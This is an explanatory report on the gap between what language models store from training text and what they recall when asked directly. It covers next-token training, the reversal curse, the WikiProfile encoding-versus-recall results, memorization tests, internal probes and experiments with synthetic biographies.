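# Why Language Models Can Continue a Text but Fail Questions About It

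## Continuing a text and answering a question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train these programs on enormous collections of documents, from which the programs learn many facts about people, places and events. But a model can correctly complete a sentence from its training data and still give a wrong answer when someone asks about the fact in that sentence.

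*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) illustrates the problem with Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. A model trained on a biography containing the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, K.Y." may well complete the prompt "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville", but it may fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" The two prompts are different inputs to the model, and the biography trained it on only the first. The failure looks strange because most people who could complete the sentence could also answer the question.

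In this report, a continuation is the text a model produces when given the beginning of a passage. A direct question is a question about a fact, given without the passage in which the fact appeared. The elicitation gap is the difference between what tests can show a model has stored and what the model gives when someone asks in the ordinary way.

Lincoln is a useful example but a poor test, because the web is full of quizzes and reference pages that ask where he was born. A model that answers correctly may have memorised the question together with its answer, without using anything it learned from the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li raise this doubt about all earlier studies that questioned models trained on internet text, so they used biographies of invented people.

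### Next-token prediction

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An uncommon name like Hodgenville is probably several tokens, but treating it as one doesn't affect the explanation here.

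A model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to a whole text, through the chain rule of probability, which Jurafsky and Martin write as a product:

P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and the upright bar means "given". The rule is exact. It holds for any probability distribution over texts, so splitting a text up in this way loses nothing. For the sentence about Lincoln it gives:

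P(Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville) = P(Abraham) × P(Lincoln | Abraham) × … × P(Hodgenville | Abraham Lincoln was born in)

Only the last factor involves the birthplace. The earlier ones involve a name and some grammar. In a real document, the last factor would be conditioned on much more text, since everything earlier on the page also comes before "Hodgenville".

Training works on these factors one by one. At each position, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token actually in the document. If the model gave "Hodgenville" a probability of 0.01, the loss at that position is about 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training can change, in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky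 and Martin point out that when the procedure moves to the next position, it discards the model's guess and supplies the correct preceding tokens from the document, a practice known as teacher forcing.

Training therefore rewards "Hodgenville" only after the words that preceded it in some document. If the fact occurs only once, in the sentence above, training raises P(Hodgenville | … Abraham Lincoln was born in). Answering the direct question depends on P(Hodgenville | Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?), which is not a factor in the product and does not appear in the loss.

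Training on a biography may still raise the probability of the right answer to a question about it. Every probability is computed from the same weights, so an adjustment made for one context changes the output in others. This effect lets models answer questions about things that appeared only as prose in their training data, but a low loss does not require it. Two sets of weights could reproduce the biography with equal loss while only one gives the right answer to the question. Which set training produces depends on other factors, including the variety of wordings in the data.

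Word order adds a difficulty of its own. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the fact that the chain rule does not care about direction. For two tokens,

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

and a text of D tokens has D! (D factorial) such orderings, all of which must give the same number if the probabilities are consistent. Left-to-right training fits one of them. Their example is a model that has met Paris only as the subject of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Further training can teach it to name the country when someone asks which one has Paris as its capital, but not to name the city when someone asks for the French capital. The usual name for this failure is the reversal curse, and Kitouni and colleagues treat it as one case of a broader one, in which a model fits a text well in the order it was trained on and badly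 in another.

In principle, a model's left-to-right probabilities already contain the answer to the reversed question. One could put every city in turn into the sentence "… is the capital of France", have the model score each version, and pick the most probable. But when the model answers the question, it only computes the probability of the next token given the preceding words, and it was never trained on that combination of words.

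The Lincoln question is a milder case because it puts the name before the city, as the biography does, and changes only the surrounding words. Reversal therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

### Base models and post-training

A model trained only to predict the next token of text is a base model. Base models are good at continuing documents but unreliable at doing what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with the GPT models, in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This response is useless to the user, but it is quite a reasonable continuation, since a page with one such exercise may well go on to another.

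Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. Instruction tuning continues training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the loss counts only the response tokens, and the instruction serves as context. Preference alignment then makes responses that human or automated judges preferred more probable and those they rejected less probable. The last stage, reinforcement learning for reasoning, rewards the model for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics.

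A language model answers a question by continuing the text, without a separate mechanism for looking things up. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles", a high probability to "Darwin". Base models can often answer questions too, because web pages contain many questions followed by answers. Post-training then makes an answer the expected continuation. A model may therefore have learned that a city name should come next and still give the wrong city.

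### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model can draw a fact from its weights or from its prompt. Facts stored in the weights during training remain available in every later conversation. Other facts are in the prompt because the user pasted in a document or the system added search results. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes the context and the activity in the network but not the weights. Whatever the model picked up from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

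A correct answer does not always show that a model's weights hold the fact. If a user pastes in Lincoln's biography and asks for his birthplace, the model can take the answer from the text, and would do so equally well for a person it had never encountered. Testing what the weights hold requires removing the text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this task closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question and has no external source to consult. *NanoKnow* (2026) pairs it with the open-book version, in which the prompt also contains a passage with the answer, taken from the model's own training data. If a model answers correctly with the passage but wrongly without it, it has understood the question but failed to answer it from its weights.

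A problem with the weights can be one of two kinds. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes them with two terms from the study of human memory, encoding and recall. Encoding means that the weights store the fact, and the evidence for it is that the model reproduces the fact in its original context. Recall means producing an encoded fact in response to a request outside that context. The title's empty shelves are failures of encoding, and its lost keys are failures of recall.

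Encoding a fact and knowing it call for different standards of proof. Calderon and colleagues accept a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in any one context that is close to the original and does not give the answer away. They count the model as knowing the fact only if it answers correctly under every wording they try, and in both directions. The difference makes sense because producing a hard-to-guess fact, even under favourable conditions, shows that the model has encoded it, while knowledge that disappears when someone rephrases the question is of little use to a user.

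A model that fails to give a fact under one prompt may still have stored it. Jiang (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, observed that a model might miss a profession when asked to fill the blank in "Obama is a _ by profession" but find it after "Obama worked as a". Any given prompt therefore sets only a lower bound on what the model has stored. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes this observation by comparing the probability the model gives the correct answer with a fixed threshold above one half, across all possible wordings of the request. A fact is prompt-agnostic if the probability is above the threshold under every wording, unanswerable if it is below under every wording, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. A birthplace that the model supplies when continuing a biography but not when answering a question is prompt-sensitive. Because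 nobody can try every wording, a verdict of "unanswerable" is always provisional.

Some researchers look for stored facts inside the network instead. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls facts that a model encodes but does not express "hidden knowledge". It looks for them by training a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. This requires access to the weights, which the companies behind most leading models do not give. The behavioural test of having a model continue the original passage works on any model that accepts a prompt.

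### Four reasons for a wrong or missing answer

A model that fails the Lincoln question may never have learned the fact, because no training document contained it or because it came up too rarely for the model to retain it in a usable form. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra computation at answering time cannot produce a fact the model never learned. This is nearly right, but a model with no record of Lincoln's birth city might still infer it from the name and location of the farm where he was born. Calderon and colleagues keep a separate category for facts that a model gets right by inference or lucky guessing without having encoded them.

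The model may also have the fact stored in its weights but fail to produce it when asked. This is the Lincoln case as Allen-Zhu and Li describe it, and everything that follows is about it. From the answer alone, this failure looks the same as ignorance, but more documents or a larger model would be the remedy only if the fact were missing. A stored fact needs a better means of access. Asking more questions does not reliably distinguish the two cases. Aijaz and colleagues classify facts by sampling repeated answers to a question, and they treat failures as missing knowledge. Because they do not supply the opening of the source article, they would count as unknown any fact the model produces only when continuing that opening. They allow that the cause might be an extraction failure that nothing can repair and consider the distinction of little practical importance, but it matters to anyone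 trying to close the gap.

Sometimes a model responds as if the prompt called for something else. A base model may follow the Lincoln question with a second quiz question. An assistant may have the opposite problem and handle an unfinished sentence oddly, because post-training has trained it to answer. Unfinished sentences are also ambiguous, because "Abraham Lincoln was born in" can truthfully continue with "1809" or "a log cabin". To avoid this ambiguity, Calderon and colleagues also test encoding with a prompt that keeps the original passage but replaces its last sentence with a question. When a model fails because it misinterprets the prompt, the failure isn't evidence for or against the weights holding the city.

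Finally, the model may decline to answer. Here it helps to keep two kinds of declining apart, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, do. An assistant may refuse a request because the answer could do harm, for example when someone asks for a stranger's social security number, and that has nothing to do with what it has stored. Or it may reply that it does not know. Nguyen and colleagues describe this second decision with a margin computed before the model has written anything:

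margin = (highest score of any token that would begin an answer) − (highest score of any token that would begin an "I don't know")

The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining if it is negative. It can still abstain when it has stored the fact, or answer confidently when it has not.

Training and testing encourage models to answer even when they are unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade models. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model optimised for such tests will guess. So a confident wrong city is weak evidence about what the model's weights store. The model could have guessed because it never stored the right city, or it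 could have stored the right city and given a wrong one anyway.

### Why forecasters should care

A model forecasting closed-book can draw only on its weights, both for particular facts (who is standing in an election, how the last one went) and for general patterns, such as how often governments lose office in a recession. If it has stored something relevant but fails to retrieve it, the forecast is worse. In backtests, the problem is instead that the model may have stored too much, since they score it on past events on the assumption that it has not stored their outcomes. Asking the model what happened is a weak way to check this, because a model that cannot name the winner of an election when asked may still have the result in its weights, and a differently worded prompt could retrieve it.

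## How the gap is measured and how large it is

Calderon and colleagues measured the gap with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions for each fact. They had 13 models from Google and OpenAI answer every question eight times without thinking and eight times with thinking, which means generating some text before the final answer. This produced about 4.5 million answers. The results below are without thinking unless stated otherwise.

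The facts were taken from Wikipedia because developers probably prioritize it when assembling training data, so even a small model is likely to have been trained on them.

### One fact, ten questions

Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as a connection between two things that the source text names in a certain order. The first is the subject and the second is the object. In one of their examples, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, so Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk is the object. When they compare direct and reverse questions, a direct question asks for the object and a reverse question asks for the subject.

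Two of the ten questions test encoding. In proposition completion, the model receives the source text up to, but not including, the name of the club where a band first played, and has to continue it. The contextual question keeps that text but replaces the unfinished last sentence with a question about where the band first played. Neither prompt contains the club's name.

Four more questions test knowledge, and the model answers them without seeing the source text. "Where did Oasis play their first show?" is a direct question, and "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is a reverse one. Each direction has two versions, one close to the article's wording and one phrased more like a user's question. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these, with three wrong options of the same type as the right one. For Oasis, the wrong options are other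 venues for the direct question and other bands for the reverse one.

Calderon and colleagues print the complete set for a different band, the Scottish group Love and Money. The completion prompt names the three founding members who came from an earlier band, Friends Again, and stops at "along with bassist". The answer is Bobby Paterson. The casual version of the direct question asks who formed the band with "the three guys from Friends Again".

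Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, wrote and screened the questions, using web search to catch any with more than one right answer. Reverse questions needed the most care. For example, *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but so did other films, so the reverse question also has to name the director. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed the screening.

### From eight answers to a profile

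A second use of the same model was grading. For each question q, the grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Neither count includes answers that are only partly right or that avoid the question. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5, so it needs at least five correct answers if all eight are gradable. Calderon and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 4,160 answers, and the two graders agreed on 98.2 per cent of them.

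A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if it passes all four of the knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without thinking, because a model that reasons first might work out the club from other things it has stored about Manchester in the 1990s. They test knowledge both ways, and sort each fact into one of five profiles:

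- Encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and doesn't know it, with or without thinking.
- Recall failure: the model has encoded the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model has not encoded the fact but gets it right with thinking.

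In fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, a model counted as knowing a fact without thinking but failed both encoding tests. Calderon and colleagues attributed these cases to noise.

### How much the models store and how much they recall

The table gives results for eight of the 13 models as percentages. The first two columns come from Calderon and colleagues, and the other two come from simple arithmetic on the published profile shares. "Not directly recalled" combines recall failures with facts that a model recalls only with thinking.

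| Model | Encoded | Directly recalled | Encoded but not directly recalled | Directly recalled, as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 69 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 47 |
| Gemma3-12b | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 37 |
| Gemma3-4b | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 24 |
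| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 6 |

Calderon and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the strongest models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts and fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Those ranges describe Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5. GPT-5.2, the later of the two GPT-5 versions in the table, encodes slightly less than 95 per cent and fails to recall slightly more than 34 per cent directly. Thinking helps the models recall a good part of what they cannot recall directly, but not all of it.

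The Gemma 3 models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (weights). The largest encoded more than five times as many of the facts as the smallest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale improves what a model stores more than what it can retrieve, since the share of facts stored but not directly recalled grew from 13.5 to about 40 per cent.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and Gemma3-1b had encoded very few. Among the facts that each model had encoded, the share it recalled directly rose from 6 per cent in the smallest model to 47 per cent in the largest, but this improvement did not keep up with the growth in the number of encoded facts.

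Rare facts were harder for the models than common ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth, using page views as a rough proxy for how often a fact occurs in training data. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. The difference was larger for recall than for encoding in all 13 models except the three smallest Gemmas.

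These results suggest that the strongest models do poorly on rare facts because of poor access, rather than the lack of capacity that earlier researchers mostly blamed. But percentage points understate the effect of rarity on encoding, because so few facts from popular pages fail to be encoded. Gemini-3-Pro's encoding failures rose elevenfold, from 0.5 per cent on popular pages to 5.5 per cent on rare ones, while its failures of direct recall slightly more than doubled, from 15.4 to 36.7 per cent. Recall failures still account for many more of the total errors.

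### Direct and reverse questions

Most of the models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, a milder form of the effect that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some of these people, every training sentence put the description before the name, and for others the name came first.

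When the training sentences put the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50.0 per cent in the trained direction and 0.0 per cent in reverse. The 50.0 per cent is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Berglund and colleagues also found that, given the description of a person whose name had always come first in training, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one from the same set. This suggests it hadn't learned even a weak reverse link that a better prompt might bring out.

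"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. For instance, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. This experiment is less controlled than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on.

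The training objective is part of the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns from left to right, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. On one reversal test, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept left-to-right prediction but also trained the model on a copy of each text with the word order reversed and the names left intact. This greatly improved its performance on reversal tasks.

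In WikiProfile the difference is much smaller. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when asked direct questions, and 74 per cent when asked reverse ones. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on reverse questions. The training data probably explains why the drop was only about 9 points here, rather than an almost total failure. Berglund and colleagues controlled every sentence about Daphne Barrington, whereas a fact on Wikipedia usually occurs in other places too, and some of those will mention the club before the band.

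The drop disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions and the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The multiple-choice format weakens this inference because it supplies the missing half of the fact. With Oasis among the options, the model does not have to recall Oasis from the Boardwalk. It can start from each band on the list and check whether the Boardwalk fits, which is the direction the article taught it. Some options are also easy to rule out. The reverse question about Love and Money asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is Friends Again. So the multiple-choice results show that the fact is in the weights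 in some form, but a model with only the forward association could produce them.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Encoding takes one success out of two, and knowledge takes four out of four. Some difference between them would appear even if the source text made no difference at all. Suppose a model had the same 90 per cent chance of passing every question, with or without the article, and that each result was independent of the others. Then it would have

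encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, or 99 per cent of facts

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or 66 per cent of facts

These figures are close to those of Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5. But real questions about the same fact are not independent, because a model that misses the Boardwalk under one wording will often miss it under another. The more a model tends to pass or fail the four questions together, the less of the gap the counting rule can explain. If it always passed or failed all six questions together, the rule would produce no gap.

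GPT-5's results by direction allow a fairer comparison. On direct questions alone, it failed to recall about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded, roughly half the 35 per cent it failed when it had to get both directions right. Even 17 per cent may be high for a single question, because each fact was asked about directly in two wordings and GPT-5 had to get both right. If the two wordings never failed on the same fact, they would fail on about 9 per cent of facts on average. GPT-5 would therefore fail a single direct question about an encoded fact roughly between one time in eleven and one time in six. The figure of about one in three applies to a stricter test, in which the model must recall the fact in both directions, however the question is worded.

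The same numbers are evidence against a simpler explanation of the gap, that some facts are weakly stored and fail every difficult test. GPT-5 passed in both directions for about 65 per cent of its encoded facts, compared with the 61 per cent expected if success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other (0.829 × 0.74). By this rough calculation, only about 8 per cent of the encoded facts failed in both directions. Most of the failures were facts that passed in one direction but not the other, which fits a problem of access better than a problem of storage.

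Flawed questions can also be mistaken for recall failures. One flawed question among the four can make a known fact look unknown, although a flawed encoding question doesn't matter if the other encoding question is sound. Calderon and colleagues checked by hand the 237 facts for which four strong models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. They then examined 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong and found three more errors. Benchmark errors may therefore account for a few per cent of the hardest cases, which is too few to explain the gap.

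The 0.5 threshold does not explain the result either. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other thresholds, and even at 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be correct, the strongest models still appeared to have encoded nearly everything. Recall failures made up a larger share of the total at stricter thresholds.

### The question form and the missing passage

An ordinary question differs from the sentence in Wikipedia in its form and in having no article before it. WikiProfile makes it possible to vary these differences one at a time. Proposition completion and the contextual question use the same article but differ in form. The closely worded direct question has the same form as the contextual question and nearly the same wording, but it comes without the article. If a model passes the contextual question about Oasis and fails the direct one, the missing article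 must be the cause.

The encoding rates in the table don't show how often this happens, because a fact counts as encoded when the model passes either task. But there is good reason to doubt that the question form is the main obstacle for these models. Post-training has taught them to answer questions, whereas they tend to handle unfinished sentences awkwardly, which is why WikiProfile includes a contextual question.

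Rewording the question did not matter much either. Across all 13 models, with and without thinking, 104 statistical tests comparing the closely worded versions with the casual ones found no significant effect after correction for the number of tests. This is a little surprising, given how much wording mattered for the older model in Jiang's example about Obama's profession. But the two WikiProfile versions are both complete questions that mention the same people and places, so the range of wordings is narrow. The tests also compare overall distributions, so the effects would cancel out if each wording helped with an equal number of different facts.

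The passage itself is therefore the most likely source of the difference. It could help by resembling the text the model trained on, which would make a stored fact easier to produce, and by giving the model enough information to guess.

### Memory and good guessing

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. For example, they instructed the screening model to reject "South Africa" as the missing words after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", because anyone could supply them without having heard of the airline. But they also gave "tennis player" as an excellent choice after a sentence that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional. A model that had never seen Broady's name could guess this fairly often. Later checks removed about two thirds of the candidates, and the final set may contain few such cases, but screening by a model does not measure how many remain.

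A more direct method is to measure how often a model completes comparable text that it cannot have memorised. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues for this comparison with a deliberately silly test. A chatbot asked to repeat a passage from its training data will do so almost perfectly, but it will do just as well with a passage written yesterday, so the repetition is not evidence of memory.

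They then ran a more rigorous test on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated before the end of the training data and 5,000 from later entries. For each passage, they gave the model 50 tokens, had it continue by always choosing the most probable next token, and checked whether the continuation matched the passage word for word.

| Length of the continuation | Passages from the training data | Passages from after the cutoff |
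|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model reproduced text from its training data 7.54 per cent of the time and unseen text about a quarter as often. It had not memorised the unseen text, so it must have got those passages right because they were predictable. Someone who tested only the training passages would have credited the whole 7.54 per cent to memory. At 50 tokens, the rate for unseen text was almost zero, and the only match turned out to have been in the training data.

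Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They give every passage a score, which can be the probability that the model produces its exact continuation, and compare the passage in question with N unseen ones:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Researchers claim that the model memorised the passage only if p is no higher than a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.01. With 999 unseen passages and a limit of 0.01, at most nine may score as high as the tested passage. The test controls how often predictable text is mistaken for memorised text. The model may still have stored a passage that fails the test, but in a form that this particular prompt does not bring out.

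The missing words in WikiProfile are usually a name, a date or a number, so most are shorter than 10 tokens. Calderon and colleagues do not describe a control that uses articles the model has not seen. They could build one by running their pipeline on Wikipedia pages about events after a model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) and counting how many of the missing facts the model supplies anyway. The count would have to include correct answers in any wording, since WikiProfile does not require an exact match.

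The Gemma results partly substitute for the missing control. Gemma3-1b writes fluent English but passed an encoding test for only 14.3 per cent of the facts, including any it had memorised. So the great majority of the facts are not obvious from the context alone. But larger models are better at guessing, and GPT-5 might infer a fact from a few details about a band when Gemma3-1b could not. If some of GPT-5's "encoded" facts are good guesses, the ones it then fails to recall are actually missing from the model, and the true recall gap is smaller by that amount. I don't think guessing could explain most of the gap, but nobody can subtract its effect without the control.

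Cooper and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which a model has memorised text but rarely produces it. They compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave to *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older book, but only 12.3 per cent would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The model gave the rest of the memorised text probabilities far above those for unseen prose, but still much too small for anyone to see the text by sampling.

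### Looking inside the model

In the same way, sampling can fail to reveal facts that a model knows. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, measures this hidden knowledge in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), using about 1,700 closed-book questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

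K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

A K of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal states and that Gekhman and colleagues trained on other questions. If the probe gives a higher K than any external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

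One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The pool had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking answers by their probability put the right one higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised that to five. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight, even though the model had never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

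The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. These are relative differences in ranking scores, so they cannot be compared with WikiProfile's percentages of facts. For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, similar to the Volvo example.

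Luck could produce a few of these. A score that ranked answers at random would put a single right answer above m wrong ones with probability 1/(m + 1), which is one in five for four different wrong answers and about one in a hundred for a hundred. A proper baseline would account for the size of each pool, much as Cooper and colleagues do with unseen text. Luck cannot explain the probe's overall advantage, though, since the external scores ranked the same pools and did worse.

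Choosing the most probable token at each step gave the correct answer 21.2 per cent of the time on average. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this modestly, to 23.7 per cent. If the correct answer was always in the pool, the probe reached 32.0 per cent. Much of the hidden knowledge was therefore of no use, because the model never generated the correct answer.

Gekhman and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation in how language models generate text. Three of them later worked on WikiProfile, in which Calderon and colleagues suggest instead that facts that seem accessible only from inside the model may depend on context to be recalled, and that the right prompt could bring them out without a probe.

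The results so far are compatible with both views. *Inside-Out* asks each question in one wording and without a source passage, so all 1,000 attempts start from the same prompt. WikiProfile shows how much difference a passage can make, but it tests different facts and mostly much larger models. Giving Gemma-2-9B an article about the Volvo B58 that stops just before the manufacturer's name would help distinguish the two views. If the model then wrote "Volvo Buses", a better prompt could have elicited the fact. If it still wrote "BMW", a user without access to the model's internals would have no obvious way to get the answer.

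## Why varied training text makes a fact easier to extract

Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented biographies to test why a model can retrieve some stored facts when asked but not others. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew all the training text and could change one feature of it at a time.

### A hundred thousand invented people

The dataset describes 100,000 invented people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program drew the first five independently at random, from 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so a model cannot guess a person's employer from their university or major. The work city is the location of the employer's headquarters.

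One of these people is Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, comes from Princeton, studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the bioS dataset, her biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and the program picked each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, everyone has a single biography, with the attributes always in the order listed above. The full name appears only at the start, and the rest of Anya's biography uses "she".

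Template prose is stiff, so Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, a language model from Meta, write a more natural biography of each person. In this dataset, called bioR, Anya is a social media strategist who loves travelling. The order of the attributes can differ between people.

Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the model on all 100,000 biographies. They then fine-tuned it on six questions with answers, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", for each person in one half of the group, and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. The 300,000 fine-tuning questions taught the model what kind of answer to give, but none were about the held-out people. If Anya is in the held-out half, the model can name her employer correctly only by luck or by using what training on her biography stored in its weights.

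### One biography or several

A model trained on one fixed biography per person predicted the next token correctly more than 99 per cent of the time when given a biography up to the start of an attribute. But it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about held-out people.

Even 9.7 per cent overstates how well the model did on most attributes. It is an average over six attributes, and much of it comes from birth dates, 33 per cent of which the model got right. The model could also have got 13.7 per cent of the work cities right by always answering New York, where many of the employers are based. If it did no better than that on work cities, its accuracy on the other four attributes averaged about 3 per cent.

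Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and left the facts alone, which they call knowledge augmentation. The table shows the results for bioS.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, in random orders | 70% |
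| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6% |

Longer training does not explain the improvement, because the number of training steps stayed the same. It works out that the model was trained on Anya's biography about 540 times in either case, as one text 540 times or as five texts about 108 times each. Repeating the full name in every sentence instead of writing "she" also helped, and so did translating the biographies into French, which brought accuracy to about 40 per cent.

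Allen-Zhu and Li found that even a model with 682 million weights, nearly 7,000 per person, trained on each fixed biography 1,350 times, still failed on questions about people left out of fine-tuning. They also tried many fine-tuning settings. Updating all the weights gave nearly perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning set and almost no correct answers about the others. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, did only slightly better, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning had simply overwritten the biographies.

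### Reading the employer from the name

To find out where a model keeps Anya's employer, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, the same kind of classifier that revealed hidden knowledge about the Volvo B58. Their position-based probe works on a biography as the model reads it:

1. Freeze the model after it has trained on the biographies, before any fine-tuning on questions.
2. Feed it a biography and stop just before each attribute. For Anya, the earliest stop comes after her name and "was born on".
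3. At each of these six points, take the list of numbers that the last layer computes.
4. Train a linear classifier, which can only add up those numbers with different weights, to predict each of the six attributes. The only other trainable part is a small adjustment to the model's input layer.

This makes 36 combinations of stopping point and attribute. If the classifier can name the employer at the earliest stop, the model must have linked the employer to the person's name, because the model has read almost nothing else by then. A classifier that succeeds only just before the employer appears indicates that the model also needs the text between the name and the employer.

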